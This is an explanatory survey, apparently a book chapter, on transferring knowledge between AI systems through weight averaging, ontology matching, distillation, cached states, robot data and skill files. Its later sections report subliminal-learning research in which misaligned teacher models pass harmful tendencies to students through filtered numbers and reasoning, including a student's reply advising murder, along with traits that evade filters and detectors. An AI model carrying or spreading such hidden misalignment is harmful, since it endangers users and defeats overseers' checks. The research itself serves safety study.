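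A task vector is useful only in a network whose units do the same jobs as those in the network it came from. In the two-unit example, the original and swapped networks compute the same function, but adding 1 to unit 1's output weight affects them differently. In the original network, the weight rises from 1 to 2, which doubles the output for positive numbers. In the swapped network, unit 1 handles negative numbers and its weight rises from −1 to 0, so the network turns every negative number into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

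Models trained from a common base can still conflict when they are combined. In the robot's case, training on cups raised a weight and training on tools lowered it, so adding the two changes gives a value that differs from the one either task reached alone. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) notes that a merged model should ideally match separate models fine-tuned for each task, but current ways of combining task vectors have not achieved this. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that DiLoCo faces a similar problem, since its copies also start from the same weights and diverge before the system combines them. Methods that reduce conflict between fine-tuned models might therefore help with pretraining too.

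### What deployed copies share

In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes Hinton telling a conference in 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This is nearly true of copies that synchronise during training. But developers generally keep the weights fixed once a model is in use, so what one copy learns in context from a user does not reach the others.

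A developer can add records of conversations to the training data for the next version, and every copy of that version can benefit. But this requires another round of training, and people decide which records to include. Deployed copies can share written notes much sooner, because notes need no training. Robot fleets come closer to Hinton's description, because one robot's experience can change the policy that all of them use, though only after the central program has trained on it.

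Adding copies also brings diminishing returns. Thousands of copies can read far more than one person could in a lifetime, but they do not learn thousands of times as fast as one copy. In one of McMahan and colleagues' digit experiments, the model took 316 rounds to reach 97% accuracy with one simulated phone per round. Ten phones per round reduced this to 87, and a hundred reduced it only to 70.

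Keeping the weights fixed after release delays the spread of useful discoveries. It also keeps a false or dangerous lesson learned in one conversation from immediately changing every other copy, although all copies already share any flaw the model acquired in training.

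## How does knowledge pass between systems built differently?

Averaging weights works only between networks whose corresponding units serve the same function. Most systems don't match that closely, so moving knowledge between them requires something both can use, such as written assertions, answers to the same questions or records of the same task.

### Matching the terms of two knowledge bases

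Hand-coded knowledge is the easiest kind to copy, because a file of assertions comes out identical every time. Combining two knowledge bases is harder, since their builders may have used one word for different things or divided up the world differently. Somebody has to work out which terms correspond, a task known as ontology matching. (An ontology is the part of a knowledge base that defines its concepts and how they relate.)

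Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, report on an annual contest between matching programs. One of their examples involves two ontologies for organising academic conferences. The first has a concept called AcceptedPaper, while the second has only papers and decisions about papers. The right match is

AcceptedPaper ≡ Paper ⊓ ∃hasDecision.Acceptance,

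which means that an accepted paper is a paper with at least one decision that is an acceptance. A program that treated AcceptedPaper and Paper as the same concept would produce a merged knowledge base in which the conference accepts everything it receives.

The contest scores each program by its F-measure, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of its matches that are right and R is the share of the right matches that it finds. The best program scored 0.941 on human and mouse anatomy, where pairing identical names scored 0.766. Scores were lower on the conference ontologies, at 0.65 for the best program and 0.53 for identical names, probably because anatomists agree on their terms more than conference organisers do.

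A few bad matches can make a merged ontology contradict itself. OAEI (2025), which runs the contest, merged the conference ontologies using each program's matches and checked for contradictions. Five of the seven programs produced concepts that nothing could belong to without contradiction, and Rejected_Paper was one of the most frequent. Matcha, the winner on anatomy, produced such concepts in 9 of the 21 ontology pairs.

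Language models are good at recognising that two terms mean the same thing, but worse at finding the closest broader term when there is no equivalent. *AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to look for a concept's equivalent in another ontology and, if it found none, to search upwards for the closest broader concept. Across four pairs of medical and food ontologies, the model found the right equivalent 75–98% of the time, but the right broader concept only 17–51% of the time. The second test is strict, because an answer one level too broad counts as wrong even though it is true.

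OpenCyc, the free portion of Cyc, could have been a common vocabulary for many knowledge bases. Its last version, in 2012, had some 239,000 concepts and links to several other collections. Cycorp withdrew it in March 2017, saying it was "fragmented" and that the technical community confused it with the other versions of Cyc. Bergman (2017), in *Fare Thee Well, OpenCyc*, suspected deeper reasons. Cycorp had promised a major new release the summer before, but OpenCyc's early advocates had left the company, and venture capital for Cyc's commercial launch had never arrived.

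Bergman's project, KBpedia, shows that hand-coded knowledge is easy to copy but hard to combine. Cycorp could not take back the copies of OpenCyc that people already had, and KBpedia kept using its local copy. But Bergman's team had already replaced OpenCyc's whole upper level because they disagreed with how it separated tangible from intangible things and events from actions. They kept the lower levels, where the classifications were less controversial.

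### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Knowledge can pass from one neural network to another through distillation, in which the second network learns to imitate the first one's answers. The two networks do not need matching concepts or units. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the best-known form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues.

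Suppose a large network, the teacher, looks at a photograph of a cup and gives a score of 5 to "cup", 2 to "bowl" and 0 to "boot". An ordinary label records only that the answer is "cup". The teacher's scores also contain the information that this cup looks more like a bowl than a boot, and the student can learn from that. To turn scores into probabilities, the training program calculates

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

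where zᵢ is the score for class i and T is the temperature. Raising T brings the probabilities closer together:

| Class | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 5 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Bowl | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Boot | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

An example shows why this helps. A student that starts with equal scores for three classes gives each a probability of one third. Training lowers the score of each wrong class in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's. At temperature 1 the gap is 0.29 for "bowl" and 0.33 for "boot", so at first the student learns little more than that the object is neither. At temperature 4 the gaps are 0.06 and 0.17, so training lowers the score for "boot" more than two and a half times as much as the score for "bowl".

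The full error is

E = a × E_label + (1 − a) × T² × Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and E_label is the ordinary error on the correct answer at temperature 1. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. The factor T² makes up for the smaller weight changes that a high temperature would otherwise cause. The number a sets how much the correct answers count, and it can be zero if nobody has labelled the examples.

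Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tried this on handwritten digits. The teacher network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller student network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The student made only 74 when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. The student answered "3" too rarely until they adjusted one number, after which it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They chose that adjustment using the test set itself, so the figure is somewhat too high.

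Even so, a student rarely copies its teacher exactly. Samuel Stanton and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that students often disagreed with their teachers on many examples, even when the students were large enough to match them perfectly, because training failed to find weights that achieved this. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, found that a small student can end up worse with a better teacher if the gap in ability between them is too large.

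### Learning from a teacher's text

Training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities requires access to those probabilities and a shared set of possible answers. For language models, that means the same vocabulary of tokens. Developers who lack either can have the teacher write text and train the student to predict it. This works between almost any two language models, through an ordinary chatbot interface, and with or without the owner's consent. But the text contains only the tokens the teacher chose, without the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives.

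Training on another model's answers transferred less ability than early results suggested. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. Human raters thought their replies were about as good as ChatGPT's, but on tests of specific abilities, the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that their training examples did not cover.

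Students gained much more when teachers began to write out their reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
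|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher, using the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, far below the 72.6% of the student trained on R1's solutions. For a model of that size, imitating a stronger model worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

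A student model may need very few examples. In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when they also forced it to think longer. The exam has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by more than three percentage points, but the gain is too large to be due to luck.

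A thousand solutions cannot contain much mathematics, so the student model probably acquired most of what it needed in pretraining. The solutions taught it how to use that knowledge by trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. An experiment by Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) supports this reading. Their student model was only 3.2% less accurate when trained on solutions with wrong final answers than when trained on correct ones, while shuffling or deleting steps reduced accuracy substantially.

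This also helps explain what students fail to acquire. Reasoning traces can teach a student a procedure, but not facts that the traces never mention. The smallest DeepSeek student scored 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. At the favourable rate of 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 3 billion bits of facts, compared with more than a trillion for R1. Very small students can also have trouble learning the procedure. Yuetai Li and colleagues found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned more from short, simple solutions than from a strong teacher's long ones.

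A system sometimes passes on things its developer didn't intend. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait.

### Grading the student's own attempts

A student that learns only from its teacher's text never sees what to do after a mistake of its own. If it makes a slip in the third line of a calculation, it is in a situation that the teacher's solutions did not contain, and further errors may follow. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the solution and the teacher grade every token. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, the reward for a token is

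r = ln p_teacher − ln p_student,

where each p is the probability that model gave to the token in that position. Suppose the student writes "17 × 6 = 112", having given "112" a probability of 0.6. The teacher, reading the same text up to that point, gives it 0.01. The reward is ln 0.01 − ln 0.6, or about −4.1, and training makes the token less likely. A token to which the teacher gives 0.9 and the student 0.6 earns about +0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning might report only that the final answer was wrong, whereas here the student gets a grade at the exact place where it went astray.

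Averaged over the student's choices, this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the two models swapped, Σ q ln(q/p). The swapped version penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, rather than for neglecting anything the teacher might write. A small student can therefore concentrate on the teacher's most common approach and ignore the rest, though this makes its output somewhat less varied.

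The exact calculation needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so developers usually use only some of these probabilities. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common version, which needs the least computation because it uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student generated. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probabilities. Both versions require the teacher to score the student's own tokens, so the standard formulation, as set out in *SimOPD* (2026), assumes that the two models share a vocabulary.

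Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models (2025) gives the clearest comparison of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. An 8-billion-parameter student that had learned from its teachers' text scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation, starting from the same student, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. The 1,800 hours exclude the time needed to train the teachers beforehand.

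An earlier version of a model can also be its teacher. Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a company's internal documents mixed with ordinary chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. They then had the original model grade the new one's replies to ordinary requests. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on the documents rose further, to 41%. This is a promising remedy for catastrophic forgetting because it requires the old model but not the old data.

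A student can learn from several teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version that sends each question to a specialist, so a mathematics model grades the mathematics and a programming model grades the code. Unlike weight averaging, this does not require the specialists' weights to be compatible. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the method earlier in training. The student continues passages of ordinary text for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher grades the continuations without anyone having to supply correct answers.

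In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades only what the student produces, so if the student never attempts a proof by contradiction, the teacher has none to grade. This is one reason to first train the student on the teacher's own text, as Alibaba did.

### Passing internal states directly

Some researchers have tried to skip the text and pass one language model's internal numbers straight to another. The receiver cannot use them as they are, because the two networks assign different roles to their units. But a simple translation may exist. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' internal representations of the same input, a researcher can look for the matrix W that minimises

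Σ ‖W aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

over many inputs, then apply it to new ones. This can work when swapping or averaging units does not, because W can build each number in the second model from a mixture of numbers in the first.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that some models produce to represent the meaning of a whole passage. They used a separate collection of embeddings from each model, so the two models did not need to share inputs. For the best pairs of models, the translated embeddings had a similarity of 0.92 to the real ones, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Separately trained networks thus seem to arrange meanings in similar patterns, even though their individual units do not correspond.

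The most common practical use is to join a vision network to a language model. For LLaVA (2023), Haotian Liu and colleagues joined two such networks, each of which supplied something the other lacked. They first trained only a single matrix between the two, using about 595,000 captioned pictures, so that the language model could process the vision network's output as if it were words. They then fine-tuned the matrix and the language model together.

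The gain is smaller between two language models. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), by Tianyu Fu and colleagues, transfers a model's cache, the numbers it has calculated for every token so far and uses to produce the next one. A small extra network translates the first model's cache and blends it with the second's, layer by layer, with learned switches controlling which layers receive anything. Both language models stay frozen while the extra network trains. On average, the combination was 8.5–10.5% more accurate than the individual models. It was also 3–5% more accurate than a pair in which the first model wrote its analysis as text for the second to read, and about twice as fast because it skipped generating that text.

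That is a modest gain given what the method requires. It needs full access to both models and a separately trained translator for each direction between every pair, so ten models would need 90 translators. The messages are also much larger than text. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache takes up 131,072 bytes per token at 16-bit precision, while a typical token of English text takes about four. People also can't read the cache as they can text.

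### From one robot body to another

Robots with different bodies pose a further problem, since a command that closes one robot's gripper may not work on another. Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration of 21 institutions, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. To train one network on them, the researchers reduced most actions to seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper. They left many differences in place, so the same seven numbers could describe a target position on one robot and a speed on another, and the network had to infer from the camera image which robot it was controlling.

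One experiment provides good evidence of transfer. Researchers tested a Google robot's control network on tasks that were missing from the robot's own training data but present in recordings of a different, smaller arm. The network succeeded at 27.3% of these tasks, and at 75.8% when trained on the robots' pooled data. When the researchers left out the smaller arm's recordings, the figure fell to 42.8%. Much of the gain therefore came from those recordings.

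Sharing helped less when the robots had less in common. CrossFormer (2024), by Ria Doshi and colleagues, learned to control 20 kinds of robot, including arms, four-legged walkers and a small quadcopter. It roughly matched networks specialised for each kind, but the researchers found that adding data from the other kinds brought no significant benefit. Later systems have concentrated on robots with arms. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025) cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although 97.6% of the examples in its first stage of training came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. Google DeepMind reported the same year that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could control a humanoid in tasks for which it had been trained only on a two-armed table robot.

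These skills can be fragile. Zhang and colleagues report results for three such networks on LIBERO-PRO, which moves the objects in familiar simulated tasks or changes the tasks themselves. OpenVLA, which learned from 970,000 of the Open X-Embodiment recordings, and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, scored zero in all six parts of the test. π0.5 averaged 12.8%. An agent that wrote a program for each task scored 23.2% without any practice. The comparison favours the agent, because it could look at the result of a failed attempt and revise its program.

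### Notes, code and skill files

A program that an agent writes is also easier to pass to another agent. Each skill in Zhang and colleagues' library is a short function with a description. New skills start as experimental, and the system promotes those that keep working, hides those that keep failing, and merges near-duplicates every few rounds. A different agent can use the library only if its robot has the same basic functions, such as moving the hand to a point or closing the gripper.

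Written procedures can carry knowledge from a neural network to a logic-based program. Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner, for example, saves a language model's checked solutions as methods. One test setting replaced the usual words for package delivery with unrelated ones, and the system still acquired useful methods. The language model could work from the formal descriptions without the familiar names, which is encouraging for transfer between knowledge bases whose terms do not match.

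Skill files in plain English require even less from the receiver. In December 2025 Anthropic published its format as an open standard, and other companies' agents, including OpenAI's Codex, can read the same files. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that skills prepared by people raised agents' average success rate by 16.2 percentage points. The benefit varied widely between fields, and on 16 of 84 tasks the agents did worse with the skills. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves before starting brought no benefit on average. Those agents had not practised the tasks, so their files could contain only knowledge already in the model, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robots saved only what had worked.

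### Choosing a channel

| Channel | How much gets through | Main cost | What the systems must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or averaging weights | Everything when copying; less when averaging | Moving large files | The same architecture and, for averaging, matching units |
| Hand-coded assertions | An exact copy | Matching terms and removing contradictions | A formal language and compatible concepts |
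| Teacher's probabilities | Much of the teacher's behaviour on the examples used | Running the teacher and training the student | The same possible outputs |
| Teacher's text | Procedures and style; only the facts it mentions | Generating the text and training the student | A language |
| Grading the student's attempts | Corrections to whatever the student tries | Running both models during training | Usually the same vocabulary |
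| Cached internal states | Slightly more than text | A translator for each pair, and very large messages | Full access to both models |
| Records from other robots | Skills that suit both bodies | Collecting recordings and retraining | Similar bodies and actions |
| Notes, code and skill files | Whatever somebody wrote down | Writing, testing and finding them | The ability to read them, and the same tools |

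Channels that work between less similar systems generally carry less information, but this matters less when the receiver has already learned a lot. A thousand worked solutions greatly improved a model already trained on trillions of words, but would have been nearly useless to an untrained one. A skill file also relies on what the model has already learned, so it can leave out everything obvious. Text is therefore a much better channel between language models than human speech's rate of 39 bits a second would suggest, because two models trained on similar data have already learned most of the same things and need to exchange only the rest.

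The best way to transfer knowledge also depends on the purpose. A manufacturer with a fleet of identical household robots can send all of them new weights overnight. To help a competitor's robot, which has a different hand and network, it could offer recordings, if the hands are similar enough, or a written note that cracked cups leak. The note would omit everything the first robot's network had learned about how a slipping cup feels, but it would be the only one of the three that the competitor's engineers could check before use.

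## What unwanted traits pass along with the knowledge?

Copying a network's weights copies its mistakes along with its skills. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 household robots, and each breaks 1% of the kinds of cup it meets. If the robots learned separately and their mistakes are unrelated, about ten of them will break an unfamiliar kind of cup. If they are copies of one robot, either all of them will break it or none will. The average number of breakages is the same, but no copy can make up for another's weakness, and anyone who finds an object that confuses one robot can confuse the whole fleet. But copies are easier to repair, because one corrected set of weights fixes every robot if somebody notices the fault.

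Asking a second copy of a language model to check the first gives little protection against an error the model is likely to make. The copies can give different answers, since they usually pick words partly at random, but they pick from the same probabilities.

### Mistakes that different models share

Using models from different companies may not solve this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

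Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and a mistake in the answer key can cause two models' correct answers to be counted as a shared error.

Models that share errors are less reliable at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues had a language model grade other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It especially overrated models from its own company.

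They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model and the same job description, three-quarters of applicants would get none. Random ranking is a low baseline, though, because firms that judged applicants perfectly would also agree on whom to reject.

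### Preferences hidden in numbers

Models can share errors because they learned from much of the same text. A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". A filter discarded every reply that broke a strict numerical format. The researchers then fine-tuned the student, which was the original model without the owl instruction, on the remaining numbers. According to Nature Asia's press summary *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. The figure was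 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, so training on just any model's numbers was not enough to produce the preference.

The procedure that passed on a harmless fondness for owls also transmitted misalignment, a tendency to behave in harmful ways that the developers did not intend. Even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned teacher's output, students trained on the rest still gave harmful replies. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from a misaligned student's reply to a user who said she had had enough of her husband.

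Computer code and written reasoning also carried traits. In the reasoning experiment, a teacher model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment, but the student trained on them still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This experiment is closest to ordinary practice, since developers often train models on other models' worked solutions.

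Cloud and colleagues then looked for signs of the trait that their filters might have missed. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's input to see whether it could pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably found it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, so their order mattered as well as which ones appeared.

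The effect also depended on the base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a message about owls that any model could learn. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

### Why the starting weights matter

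Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this pattern. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, w₀, and the teacher then learns something that changes its weights to w₀ + d. The developer then trains the student to match the teacher's outputs on chosen inputs, which may have nothing to do with what the teacher learned.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, set out equations from which the main steps follow. Let J be a table of how much each output would change if each weight rose slightly. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J d. Training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

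s ≈ η Jᵀ J d,

where η is the step size, as before, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To find out whether this step leads towards the teacher, multiply each weight's change in s by the same weight's change in d and add up the results:

d · s ≈ η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0.

If the total is positive, the step points at least partly towards the teacher's weights. The total cannot be negative because it is a square multiplied by a positive number. It is zero only if the two models' outputs on the chosen inputs are the same, to this approximation. Otherwise, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's, whatever the inputs were.

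Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a network whose output on a number prompt is 2a + b, where a and b are two of its weights. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a by 0.1, so its output on the number prompt rises by 0.2. The student is then trained to match that output. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises its a by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04 and its b by 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02. The student has now acquired two-fifths of the change in a that produced the teacher's owl preference. If another network's owl preference depends on a third weight, c, which has no effect on this output, that network can match the same number without changing c, so the preference does not pass.

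The theorem covers one small training step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole process in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues 100 times. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three meaningless extra outputs. The teacher learned to read digits, which also changed the extra outputs because they depend on the same inner layers. The student started from the teacher's original random weights and learned only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never trained on a digit, but it could then read 55% of them on average, with results ranging from 26% to 76%, compared with 10% for guessing.

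At each training step, the researchers compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would have improved its digit reading. The two were almost at right angles, but they agreed slightly on 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The student's digit reading had therefore come from very small improvements that added up over training.

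The theorem does not guarantee that much will pass. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained ordinary networks, for comparison, to recognise both digits and clothes. They then trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, and a student from the same starting point to copy only the teacher's answers about digits. A narrow network passed on about 41% of the confusion, wider ones passed on less, and convolutional networks passed on almost none. In a separate test with extra outputs, transfer also weakened when the teacher had moved very far from the shared starting point, where the approximation behind the theorem no longer holds.

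### How an instruction becomes a preference

The owl experiment needs a further explanation, because the teacher's weights had not changed. It differed from the student only in the instruction in its input.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, recorded a model's internal values on many prompts, first with an instruction to love a certain animal and then with a neutral one. The average difference is called a steering vector because adding it to the internal values steers the model's behaviour much as the instruction does. When a teacher model was given the vector instead of the instruction, students trained on the numbers it wrote picked up the preference for the animal. When the researchers kept the teacher's instruction but removed the vector, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Training on the teacher's numbers had shifted the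 student's internal values in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference.

Adding the vector v to a model changes what it says about animals and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model can match those numbers by learning something close to v, and it then acquires the preference too. Another model represents the same preference with a different vector, which affects its numbers differently. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own vector for the preference to OLMo, the model became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with that preference. Learning to predict Qwen's numbers would therefore not give OLMo the preference.

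This account also helps predict which traits will pass to students. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change Qwen's favourite animal, and its students did not acquire those preferences.

Most of the numbers may contribute little to passing on a trait. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how strongly each token pointed to an owl-loving teacher rather than a neutral one. On average, five tokens accounted for about two-thirds of the total difference in a sequence.

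A test for the teacher's exact trait can miss some of what the student has acquired. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers 30 different favourite colours and found that students often moved towards related colours too. A preference learned from numbers can also affect generated images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers, then used them to process the text prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the student's preferred animal more often than it did with the original model, but preferences for colours and styles did not carry over to the images.

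### A fragile effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular method of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weights W₀ and learns a restricted correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A,

where B and A are two thin tables of numbers, r is their shared narrow dimension, called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only about 65,500. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. At much higher ranks the effect weakened, and it disappeared when all the weights could change.

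The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, using one of three system prompts, and then asked the students to name their favourite animal. The table shows how often the rank-32 students' answers contained "wolf".

| System prompt during training | Tested with "You are Qwen…" | Tested with "You are ChatGPT…" | Tested with no system prompt |
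|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

In each column, the preference is strongest when the test uses the same prompt as the training. This makes the effect less likely to spread by accident, but harder to detect. A tester who used a different prompt could miss a preference that appears 96% of the time under the training prompt.

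The paper's title is too broad if it is meant to cover every network, since Kitkana and Arora's digit readers did not use LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning in language models only with LoRA, but both their team and Nief's worked mainly with small open models. The effect was stronger and more consistent in OpenAI's models, which Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned through a service whose methods OpenAI has not disclosed. So it is uncertain how much would pass when a large developer retrains all of a model's weights.

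The requirement for a shared base also has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. One possible reason is that answers on many subjects reveal more of a trait through their meaning than lists of numbers do, and any model can learn from that meaning.

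### Blocking a trait that nobody has noticed

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reviews the available countermeasures. Inoculation prompting adds the teacher's instruction, such as "You love owls", to the student's training examples. The instruction can then account for the unusual numbers, so training needs to change the student's weights less. But a developer has to know about the teacher's preference for owls to write this instruction. Kitkana and Arora's method of removing part of each training step has the same limitation, because they had to know that the unwanted trait was digit reading.

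Consensus decoding combines models trained on several datasets for the same task, and can keep a trait out of the final output if only a minority of the datasets carry it. Individual models can still acquire the trait, and the method would fail if one teacher had written all the data.

Another approach, liminal training, penalises the student early in training for moving away from its original outputs, then gradually relaxes the penalty. It had worked in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it reduced accuracy only from 55% to 49%. The student learned more slowly at first but caught up as the penalty faded.

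Paraphrasing seems more promising for ordinary text, because it destroyed the signal in Schrodi and colleagues' tests and a developer can use it without knowing the trait. It is less suitable for numbers, which cannot be paraphrased. A developer can also inspect the student after training. Amjith and colleagues report that their "weight lens" identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone, including traits that never showed up in generated images. But their students had simple preferences, and a tendency to deceive might be harder to recognise.

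### What a fresh student leaves behind

Distillation can also remove unwanted abilities. Developers sometimes use a process called unlearning to suppress a dangerous skill in a model, such as helping someone build a weapon. The skill often returns after a little further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that it returns much more slowly in a new network trained to imitate the model that had undergone unlearning.

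Researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean standing in for a dangerous skill. They trained a second model, the oracle, on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched the oracle's in both languages, so that it behaved as if it had never learned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language far faster than the oracle learned it. Much of its Korean must therefore have remained in its weights. A third network, which started from random weights and was trained to match the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

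An oracle is rarely available, because making one means finding and removing every dangerous document before pretraining. The researchers instead used standard unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then trained a fresh network to imitate the result. The unlearning methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The student kept its English and was much harder to retrain in Korean than its teacher. In some cases, it was nearly as hard to retrain as a model that had never been trained on Korean. Similar experiments removed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

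Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student starts from

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise,

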